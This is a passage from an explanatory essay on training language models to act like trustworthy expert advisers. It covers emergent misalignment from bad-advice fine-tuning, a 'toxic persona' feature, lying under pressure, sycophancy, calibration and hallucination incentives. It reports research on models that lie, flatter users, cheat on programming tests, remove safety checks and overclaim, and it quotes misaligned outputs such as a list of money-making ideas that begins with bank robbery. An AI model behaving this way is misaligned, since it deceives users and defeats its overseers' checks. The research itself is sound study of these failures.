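Accuracy isn't enough either. A financial adviser who earns commission on a fund can describe its returns correctly and still work against his client by leaving out that an almost identical fund charges a third of the fee. By contrast, a doctor who blamed stress for an ulcer in 1975 was wrong but meant well.

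It is unclear whether a language model has intentions as a doctor does. Good will in a model is best understood as a pattern of giving answers that help the asker and avoid creating false beliefs, even when the prompt or the training reward favours something else.

### Training examples as evidence about a character

According to Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, training data could create or destroy this pattern by changing the Assistant, the character that later training refines. To predict the effect of a training example, a developer can ask what sort of character would give the example's answer to its question. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character in other situations too.

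An example with invented numbers shows how this might work. Suppose the odds are initially 999 to 1 that the Assistant is conscientious rather than malicious. A conscientious adviser gives harmful advice 1% of the time, and a malicious one does so only 50% of the time because it has to seem trustworthy. Each harmful answer in the training data multiplies the odds of malice by 50, and each good answer roughly halves them. Two harmful answers in a row make malice more likely than not. In a large mixed dataset, malice becomes the better explanation once more than about 15% of the answers are harmful.

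However, a well-meaning but incompetent adviser might also give harmful advice half the time, so we can distinguish him from the malicious one by the kind of errors he makes, but not by the number. His mistakes should sometimes help the client and sometimes hurt, while the malicious adviser's mistakes consistently hurt.

The best evidence for the persona selection model comes from experiments that changed the training requests but not the answers. Training a model to slip security holes into code made it malicious in unrelated conversations. When the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, the same answers did not have this effect. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and for playing a bully in a school play.

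Other results are consistent with this. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. Another model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

Some evidence also comes from inside the networks. Researchers found a direction in the internal activity of several assistants that tracks how Assistant-like the model's behaviour is. The same direction exists in their base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. But Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make such evidence look stronger than it is. They also think it is somewhat too strong to treat later training as only updating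 on evidence, as the calculation above does.

If the account is roughly right, developers should care about what an answer implies as well as what it achieves. Suppose a hospital doesn't want its assistant to discuss staff records. Training it to say "I have no such records" keeps them private, but it also rewards a lie. Training it to say "I can't discuss those records" keeps them just as private and rewards a true answer.

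### Bad advice in one field and misbehaviour in others

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect of insecure code in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with vulnerable code, and called it emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material.

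Turner and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. They used much smaller models, and one with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study. Researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. The fields were health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer, then tested them on 44 prompts, mostly about other topics. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something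 illegal or unethical.

Training on wrong answers in each field caused significant misalignment, but training on correct answers did not. For example, when a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones, which matters because reviewers are likely to miss subtle errors. The difference may be partly an artefact of the grading, since models trained on obviously wrong answers more often gave absurd replies, which the grader classed as incoherent instead of misaligned.

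GPT-4o was told to write the wrong answers, so its text may have carried traces of a character who misleads on purpose. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this concern with reinforcement learning. A reasoning model, o3-mini, wrote its own answers, and a grader rewarded inaccurate ones. The grader's score was the only training signal, but misalignment still emerged in many of the fields they tested. Some of the trained models referred in their written reasoning to playing a "bad boy" or a similar character.

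The researchers also compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment, which they called the "toxic persona", responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. This supports the persona selection model, because fine-tuning seems to have amplified a character GPT-4o had already learned from human text.

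Wang and colleagues then varied the proportion of bad answers, keeping the total at 6,000 answers. They also tried to repair a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. The table shows the main results.

| Training data | Effect on GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| 5% insecure code or subtly wrong health advice | No measured misalignment, but more toxic-persona activity |
| 25% subtly wrong health advice | Mild misalignment |
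| 75% insecure code | Mild misalignment |
| Repair with secure code | Misalignment falls to 0.1% within 35 training steps |
| Repair with correct health advice | Misalignment falls to 0.5% within 35 training steps |

Each step used four examples, so the repair took little data. (The paper gives 120 examples in one place and 200 in another.) But on a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour were still more common than normal after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. A small amount of good data from any field may suppress the bad character, but correcting a specific bad habit, such as writing insecure code, seems to need data from the same field.

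Adding ordinary material to the training data may prevent much of the misalignment that bad advice causes. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on the three bad-advice datasets from Turner and colleagues, with ordinary chat making up half of the training data. Only one, a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%, give or take 8 points. The models had only 8 or 9 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that a larger model could safely be trained on data that is half bad advice.

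### Honest mistakes in expert data

A developer who hires specialists to write answers will get some wrong ones, but few meant to do harm. Wang and colleagues tested this more realistic case in an appendix by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions that people had written for real software, and on 5,039 poor human answers to mathematics questions. They used sound human code and answers for comparison.

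After only 5 to 10 training steps, some of the models gave slightly incoherent and misaligned answers. But the effect was nearly the same whether the human data was sound or flawed, and the toxic-persona feature was not very active. Among models that stayed below a threshold for incoherence, misalignment was under 1% for every dataset. Having GPT-4o lightly rewrite the human text reduced both problems, so its unfamiliar style was probably part of the cause.

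This is encouraging for anyone training on expert answers, but the evidence is weak because the threshold may have excluded the models that learned the most from the flawed data. The researchers say they can't rule out emergent misalignment from human datasets.

The persona selection model gives a reason to expect the same result. A tired cardiologist's mistakes look like those of someone who means well. The greater danger is probably errors that all favour someone other than the patient, such as those made by doctors with a financial interest in one drug. Each error might pass review as a reasonable opinion, but together they fit a character who puts his own interests before the patient's. No experiment described here has tested this.

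Developers can take some precautions without finding every error. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that data are correct, especially the data used near the end of training. The experiments with changed requests suggest that if a dataset has to include doubtful answers, developers can make clear in the prompt what they are, for instance by asking what a 1975 textbook would have advised about ulcers. The answer is then a correct report of an old opinion and no longer suggests that the Assistant gives bad advice.

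### Lying under pressure

Avoiding malicious data doesn't guarantee an honest model. Ren and colleagues found that many models lie under pressure in MASK, their honesty benchmark. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarises the benchmark's six kinds of pressure. In some cases, the model has to invent statistics or continue a draft that contains falsehoods. In others, its instructions encourage it to tell the user something that contradicts its private information, or it has already made a false statement and must either stand by it or correct it.

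The lying rates alone make the models look more honest than they were, because MASK didn't count it as a lie when a model evaded the question, refused or had no consistent belief. None of the leading models in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases.

To check that these were really lies, Ren and colleagues then asked GPT-4o whether its last statement had been true, using a question designed to remove the pressure. Its replies matched the benchmark's label 83.6% of the time. So the model could usually identify its own false statements once the pressure was removed.

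An instruction to respond honestly and truthfully raised the honesty score by 12.2 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and 8.8 for Llama-2-13B. Training that pushed the models' internal representations towards those of an honest speaker added 6.6 and 13.1 points. These are old, small models, and many lies remained with either method.

Because honesty didn't improve with training compute, Ren and colleagues attribute high honesty scores to developers' design choices and fine-tuning. The wide gap between the scores of gpt-oss-120b and Code World Model on the same test is consistent with this explanation.

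MASK measures only part of good will. It tests for false statements but not misleading omissions, so the financial adviser who kept quiet about the cheaper fund would pass.

### Telling users what they want to hear

A sycophantic model gives a false answer because the user seems to prefer it. This failure differs from those in MASK, where the pressure usually comes from an assignment and the person who receives the false statement may well want the truth. Ren and colleagues cite Perez and colleagues (2022), who found that models changed their answers to appeal to different audiences.

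A simple test for sycophancy is to ask a question neutrally, then again with the user's own view attached. But changing an answer isn't always sycophantic, because an objection can be a good reason to check again. Suppose users object, without giving reasons, to 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. A model that abandons 30 of each is responding to the objection regardless of whether its answer was right. A second model that abandons 5 correct answers and 60 wrong ones becomes more accurate because of the objections. A test that counts only changed answers would rate the second model as worse, because it changed 65 answers and the first changed 60.

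Training on people's ratings can encourage sycophancy, since raters may reward agreement or a persuasive mistake. Chen and colleagues (2025), as described by Marks and colleagues, found directions in models' internal activity for traits including sycophancy, "evil" and a propensity to hallucinate. Training data, instructions and examples in the prompt could all strengthen or weaken these traits. Marks and colleagues also report that when researchers inject a feature that is active on sycophantic human text, the Assistant becomes sycophantic. So a model can learn to flatter from human text before anyone rates its answers.

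This is a problem for training on expert conversations, because experts sometimes flatter clients too. A consultant who praises a weak business plan to keep the contract gives the model an example of sycophancy, even if she knows a lot about business.

### Deriving motives from a formula

Instead of hoping that examples suggest the right character, a developer could define a motive and generate the examples from it. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tried this with GPT-4o. They created one agent that cares only about its own payoff and a "moral" agent that also asks what would happen if everyone acted as it does. The moral agent maximises

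(1 − κ) × (its expected payoff) + κ × (its payoff if the other player used the same strategy)

with κ set to 0.5. For the self-interested agent, κ is zero.

The training examples came from a game in which two players move in turn and each can cooperate or defect. In one example, each player gets 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 90 and the other gets 34. The agent is equally likely to move first or second. It assumes that 33% of opponents cooperate when moving first, 28% cooperate in response to cooperation, and 11% cooperate in response to defection. The formula gives the following scores for two strategies, both of which defect in response to defection.

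| Strategy | Expected payoff | Payoff if both players use it | Moral agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first, but exploit a cooperator | 51.2 | 62.0 | 56.6 |
| Cooperate first, and return cooperation | 49.7 | 81.0 | 65.3 |

The self-interested agent should therefore choose the first strategy and the moral agent the second. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned each agent on 400 examples with the calculations written out, then had it play six versions of the game 50 times each. The table shows how often each player cooperated, with results from an earlier study of people for comparison.

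| Player | When moving first | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Self-interested agent | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Moral agent | 98% | 89% | 6% |

The original GPT-4o cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs, which looks more like agreeableness than moral reasoning. Describing a self-interested or moral motive in the prompt didn't fix this, but training on 400 examples produced two clearly different agents.

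The motives were not entirely coherent. In one version of the game, the self-interested agent cooperated every time, even though its own stated estimates of its opponent implied that cooperating first would earn 27.5 points on average and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training set contained too many cases where cooperating first was the best move.

The effects of fine-tuning also transferred somewhat to new situations. None of the fine-tuning examples was about pricing, but the agents' prices differed when two copies of each set prices in a simulated market, with a prompt that emphasised long-run profit. The average price was 1.84 for GPT-4o, 1.73 for the self-interested agent and 1.64 for the moral agent, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.93. There were only three runs for each pair.

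The agents also rated from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to buy a self-driving car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more lives. The self-interested agent's average fell from 87.5 with a coworker on board to 20 with a family member. The moral agent's average barely changed (67 and 66), but the original GPT-4o's was also fairly stable (71 and 66), so fine-tuning may have contributed little to this consistency.

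Training on selfish choices did not obviously make the self-interested agent malicious. In another crash scenario, it always judged that the car should swerve to save ten pedestrians, even with itself as the passenger. The persona selection model may explain why. The training prompts told the agent to maximise its own payoff, so it was following instructions when it chose selfishly. But GPT-4o gave the same judgement before fine-tuning, and the safety tests that Lu and colleagues ran were not designed to detect emergent misalignment.

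The experiment shows that a developer can install a decision rule with little data. Installing good will would be harder. Even the moral agent's formula includes only the agent's own payoffs, not the gains to customers from its lower prices. An adviser's formula would have to give weight to what happens to the person asking. Only the cancer patient who wants to travel can say how her adviser's formula should weigh extra months against how she wants to spend them.

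### Does good behaviour in tests carry over?

A sceptic may object that we can't infer from a well-behaved persona what the model would do elsewhere. Marks and colleagues discuss a popular image of this worry, in which the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off.

They also give a more ordinary example, in which a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If a developer trains the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. Bob sincerely doesn't know the answer, so neither character lies, and a test of either character's honesty would not detect that the user gets a false impression of what the system knows.

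Some results support the sceptic. Wang and colleagues studied a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on programming tests about 80% of the time. It scored 0% on their 44 misalignment prompts, so testing only for malice would have made it look safe. But it was more likely than a non-cheating version to answer confidently when it lacked the tools a question required, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task.

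However, training on correct health advice repaired a model that insecure code had made misaligned, so behaviour in one area is some evidence about behaviour in others. The experiments show that both good and bad behaviour can spread well beyond the training examples. Internal measurements can also detect problems that don't appear in a model's answers. When the researchers trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tests, its toxic-persona activity rose even though its misalignment score stayed at 0%.

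Marks and colleagues add that later training can most easily produce a helpful assistant by reusing characters the model already knows, without creating a new agent behind them. Outside conversations, trained models mostly continue text as base models do and show no sign of a hidden goal. For example, when a request for a poem about cats lacked the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as part of a computer file.

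But training the Assistant can also change text that isn't in the Assistant's voice. In one test, the user's side of a conversation described a coin flip that would decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one it strongly prefers not to do, and stopped before the result. The model continued the user's text with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Across many such prompts, its base model usually gave the two results about equal probability.

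Marks and colleagues don't claim to know how complete their account is, and they expect that much more reinforcement learning could make it less complete. Good behaviour in tests is some evidence of how a model will behave in untested situations, but it is weakest where deception would be rewarded. For an expert simulator, those situations include advising a client who wants reassurance, working for an employer with something to sell, and being graded by a system that gives credit for confidently claiming to have checked something.

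## Rationality: calibration, consistency and doing better than single experts

A knowledgeable and well-meaning adviser can still reason badly. He may be certain about everything, give two similar patients opposite answers about whether a drug is safe, or abandon a sound diagnosis because the patient seems displeased. Rationality here means avoiding these three faults, and an evaluator can test a model for each without determining how it thinks.

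When a calibrated model states 70% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time. A consistent model that gives an 80% chance that a drug is safe also gives a 20% chance that it is unsafe, however the user words the question. A rational model changes its answer in response to evidence but not pressure.

How much an unexplained objection should count depends on when users object. If they object to 60% of wrong answers and only 20% of right ones, a model that was 80% confident should lower its confidence to

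(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 57%

If users object to right and wrong answers equally often, it should stay at 80%.

Calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If half the statements in a set are true, a model that knows nothing about them can be perfectly calibrated by answering "50%" every time. A good expert simulator needs to be well informed as well as calibrated.

### Why error-free text still produces errors

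In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a base model would make false statements even if its training text contained none. Their proof compares writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. The judge's test consists half of valid statements and half of random false ones. The main result is

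error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, compares the total probability that the model and the training text give to the statements the judge accepts. Pre-training tends to make it small.

Suppose the training text never mentions a certain woman's birthday, so the model gives each of 365 dates the same probability. With 364 false dates, the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability of 1/365 is just below that, so the judge rejects them all, including the right one, and gets half of its test wrong. The formula then gives an error rate in writing of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. This bound is almost exact, since a model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times out of 365.

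Kalai and colleagues also expect that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen only once in a sample indicates how much the sample has missed. The text mentions each capital city many times, so models rarely get capitals wrong. Much specialist knowledge is probably more like birthdays. For example, a side effect may appear in a single case report.

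But hallucination is not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a table or a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Their theorem applies only when a model's probabilities match those of its training text. An expert simulator needs a different kind of calibration, in the confidence it expresses to its user. A model that replies "I don't know" when asked for the woman's birthday may be describing its own knowledge well even if it predicts the text badly.

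### How scoring rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth could give partial credit, but might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

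They propose stating a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then scores, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives it as 2 in one place, apparently by mistake.) A model that is 60% confident would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it should abstain. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, it would score 0.6 on average by answering and 0 by abstaining.

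The rule also changes which policy scores higher in the earlier example of 1,000 questions. A model that had learned from an expert to answer everything got 640 right and 360 wrong, while a model that answered only what it knew got 600 right and none wrong.

| Confidence target | Penalty per wrong answer | Always answers | Answers only what it knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 640 | 600 |
| 50% | 1 | 280 | 600 |
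| 75% | 3 | −440 | 600 |
| 90% | 9 | −2,600 | 600 |

Guessing scores higher only in the first row. The guesses were right 10% of the time, so with a penalty of one ninth of a point per wrong answer, the two policies would score the same.

Something similar happens with real models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answers nearly all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two. A model that is told the rule can guess when a wrong answer does little harm, as in a pub quiz, and abstain when it could do a lot, as when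 a patient asks about a dose.

They also tried a simple consistency check on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This reduced wrong answers for all four models, but it also reduced right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. (The check can't catch a mistake that a model makes both times.)

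The argument about incentives is convincing but limited. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. GPT-5-mini shows that a developer can train a model to abstain even though popular leaderboards penalise abstaining. The proposed rule also treats all wrong answers to a question as equally bad, a simplification that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. For example, slightly understating how much weight a lift can carry is much less dangerous than overstating it.

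### Training for calibrated confidence

Instead of changing the tests, developers can change the reward in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, so it has the same flaw as accuracy scoring. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model state its confidence after each answer, and used the reward

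correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the quality of forecasts.

Suppose a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 60% confidence, its average reward is 0.6 − (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²) = 0.36. If it states 95%, its average reward falls to about 0.24. In general, a model that states the true probability *p* gets an average reward of *p*². Because *p*² increases with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

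The correctness term is necessary because a reward for calibration alone would give a perfect score to a model that deliberately answered wrong and stated 0% confidence. With the combined reward, this strategy earns 0, which is worse than any honest attempt.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers removed one or both from two thirds of the examples so that the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

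| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reinforcement learning with the calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks, ordinary training made calibration worse than the base model's, while the new reward roughly halved the error. But the remaining error of 0.21 is still large. A model that claimed 80% confidence and was right 59% of the time would have the same error.

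Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to think about its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues prompted the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

Damani and colleagues also tested the effect of demonstrations. Before training on mathematics, they fine-tuned one version of the model on 500 examples in which a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, analysed the uncertainty of a solution. On unfamiliar tasks, this lowered calibration error from 0.25 to 0.18, but it also lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 43.8%. They suspect that the fine-tuning caused the model to lose some of what it had learned earlier.

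Consistency improved along with calibration. If only one answer to a question can be right, a model's confidence in all its different answers should add up to no more than 100%. After training with the new reward, the totals on HotpotQA clustered around 100%. On unfamiliar questions they often exceeded 100%, though by less than after ordinary training, so the model could still be confident in two contradictory answers.

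This reward teaches a model to state how confident it is in each guess, so the user can decide which guesses to act on. A confidence of 60% might be enough for settling a bet, but it isn't enough for choosing a drug dose. The reward doesn't teach the model to abstain, because even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns slightly more than nothing. Newer methods build on the same idea. For example, *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

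### How well current models judge their own answers

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 frontier models on 200 private questions. It used the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and a model that always states 50% scores 0.25. Several models scored worse than a calibrated random guesser, even though their accuracy was reasonable. Scores generally improved with more reasoning and larger models, but newer models were not always better calibrated, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

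Two of the models also scored better than the human tester, but with only one tester, this is weak evidence of how models compare with experts. The Brier score rewards knowledge as well as calibration, so two perfectly calibrated models can score differently. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence scores 0.09, while one that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% scores a worse 0.24.

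Researchers disagree about why stated confidence is often unreliable. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper in favour of a different kind of model, argues that language models have learned how people express confidence but not how often people are right when they express it. On this view, a model can copy an expert's "I'm fairly sure" without having the expert's grounds for saying it.

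*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contained a well-calibrated estimate of their accuracy. But the models' stated confidence depended on a separate, almost unrelated direction in that activity (the cosine similarity was below 0.04, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal estimate substantially reduced calibration error in every model tested.

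These findings are compatible, because a model may copy how people express confidence and separately represent how likely it is to be right. If so, training for calibration mainly has to connect the two, which would help explain how Damani and colleagues improved calibration so much without making the model more knowledgeable.

### How imitation can beat its teachers

A model that imitates experts can also give better answers than any of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with chess. They trained small networks to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, and limited each network's training data to players below a certain rating. The data included the moves and results, but not the players' ratings or a picture of the board.

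Two networks, one trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and the other on games by players rated up to 1300, both played at a level of about 1500, but only at a low temperature. Temperature controls how often the software picks less likely moves. At 1, it draws moves in proportion to the network's probabilities, and near 0, it almost always picks the most probable move.

At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator of many players plays like a team that picks a random member to make each move. If every member is equally likely to be picked in every position, the team can't do better on average than its best member. At a low temperature, the imitator plays the move that would get the most votes from the players. Weak players occasionally blunder, but in different ways, so a blunder rarely gets the most votes. Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the temperature helped a lot in a few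 positions and little in most.

A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. Consistent with this, the moves in the 1500 data were less varied, at least in the common positions where the researchers could measure variety. They add that their result concerns removing errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

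### When a majority is no better than its members

Suppose three experts answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

The gain depends on how their errors overlap.

| How the errors overlap | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 78.4% |
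| Independent on half the questions, identical on the other half | 74.2% |
| All three make the same errors | 70% |
| Every error is shared by exactly two experts | 55% |

The last row shows that a vote can be worse than a single expert. Each of the three experts gets 30 questions in 100 wrong, for a total of 90 errors. If exactly two experts are wrong whenever any expert is, the majority is wrong on 45 questions.

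A rational model would also report how the experts' votes were split. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right 93% of the time and a two-to-one answer only 70% of the time. A model that always picks the most probable answer and states it in the same confident tone is more accurate than any of the three experts, but it leaves out how reliable each answer is, which the user needs to know.

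Voting also lowers accuracy when each expert is more likely to be wrong than right. If the three experts are right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time. This can happen on particular questions even when the experts are good overall. In 1975, for example, most doctors were wrong about the cause of ulcers, so a majority vote of a thousand doctors would have been more likely to be wrong than a single doctor.

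When a question has many possible wrong answers, though, the right one can win with far less than half the vote. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used an invented world of people, places and relationships, with simulated experts who each knew only some of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. GPT-2, a small, old model, was trained on paragraphs these experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, it answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the experts who knew a fact agreed on it, while the others' false beliefs were spread across many wrong answers.

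Real misconceptions are rarely so scattered. Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share them, and show that a model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. For example, suppose 100 texts discuss whether two drugs interact. Pharmacologists, who are right 90% of the time, wrote 60 of them, and laypeople who all share the same misconception wrote the other 40. The correct answer then appears in 54 texts, a majority. If the pharmacologists wrote 40 and the laypeople 60, it appears in 36.

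In their experiments, models trained on text from simulated specialists who each knew just 1% or 10% of the facts were almost perfectly accurate, provided there were enough specialists and they mostly wrote about their own fields. Accuracy fell as the specialists wrote more about other fields. This effect probably explains much of a chatbot's broad competence, since cryptographers write most of the serious text about cryptography and lawyers write most of the serious text about law.

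A harder way to surpass experts is to combine what they know. One specialist may know that a drug blocks an enzyme, and another that the body uses this enzyme to clear a second drug, while neither knows that taking both drugs is dangerous. Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that required two facts from different experts' fields. A Llama model with a billion parameters had learned nearly all of the individual facts, but it answered only 34% of the combined questions, compared with 20% for simple statistical shortcuts. Rephrasing the facts in more varied ways raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%.

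These experiments used small models in artificial worlds, so the percentages don't carry over to current systems. But they clarify the earlier argument that a perfect imitator repeats its teachers' mistakes. An imitator can discard mistakes its teachers make independently, defer to whichever teacher knows the subject, and sometimes connect facts that no single teacher has connected. It can't learn a fact that nobody wrote down by taking a vote among its teachers.

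A developer who hires three cardiologists to answer the same questions may gain little if all three learned from the same guideline. A cardiologist, a pharmacologist and a statistician might be more useful together, even if each is slightly less accurate on average, because they make different mistakes.

### Exam scores above an expert's

Models now do better than individual experts on some difficult exams. People with relevant PhDs score about 65% on GPQA Diamond, a science test, while OpenAI reports 96% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Even if OpenAI's figure were several points too high, the gap would be large. A model trained only to predict a typical specialist's answers would do much worse on such questions.

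The score doesn't measure how the model behaves when it doesn't know the answer. GPQA is one of the benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining, and its questions have four options. A model that knew 95% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 96%. A model that knew 96% and admitted that it didn't know the others would get about the same score, but it would be safer to consult.

Longer answers are also more likely to contain a mistake. If each claim in a treatment plan has a 96% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, a plan with 20 claims has only a 44% chance of being entirely right. A single wrong dose can spoil the whole plan, whereas a mistake on an exam affects only the question it's in.

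The exam's questions also differ from a patient's. Their writers chose questions that have one agreed answer, included everything needed to solve them, and listed the answer among the options. A patient may leave out the symptom that matters, ask about the wrong illness, or raise something that no doctor has yet worked out. The expert who scores 65% is dependable at work because she can examine the patient, look things up, ask a colleague or say that she doesn't know, and the exam allows none of these. *K-Bench* also found that scientific agents can score highly and still overclaim.

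Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) studied a model's confidence on unanswered questions in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and give its probability of proving or disproving each one. It was to select only conjectures for which it estimated that probability to be at least 50%. An audit excluded 13, and the model attempted the other 87.

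The probabilities helped predict which conjectures it would resolve. The area under the ROC curve was 0.714, which means that if you pick one conjecture it resolved and one it didn't, it had rated the resolved one higher about 71% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for random ratings. The area measures only the ranking, so it would have been the same if every probability had been 30 points too high.

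A mathematician deciding which conjecture to try first only needs the model to rank them, and she can check any proof that results. A patient with an unusual combination of illnesses usually can't check the advice she gets, so she needs to know whether "80% confident" means that the model is right four times out of five on cases like hers. An exam on settled questions doesn't measure that.

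## What expert labels contain and how often they are wrong

Specialists write the questions and answer keys for the exams used to test models, and they supply much of the material that developers train models on. What a model can learn from them depends on how they record what they know and how often they are wrong.

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The usual advice is no, because taking both raises the risk of serious bleeding, and paracetamol is usually safer. A doctor can give this advice to a model as any of five kinds of label.

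| Form | Example | What the model can learn | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer | "Avoid ibuprofen, because it can cause bleeding with warfarin. Try paracetamol, and call your clinic if you need it for more than a few days." | One good answer, word by word | Which words matter, and which other answers would do |
| Preference | She picks "Take paracetamol instead" over "Ibuprofen is fine with food" | Which of two answers is better | Why it is better, and whether it is good |
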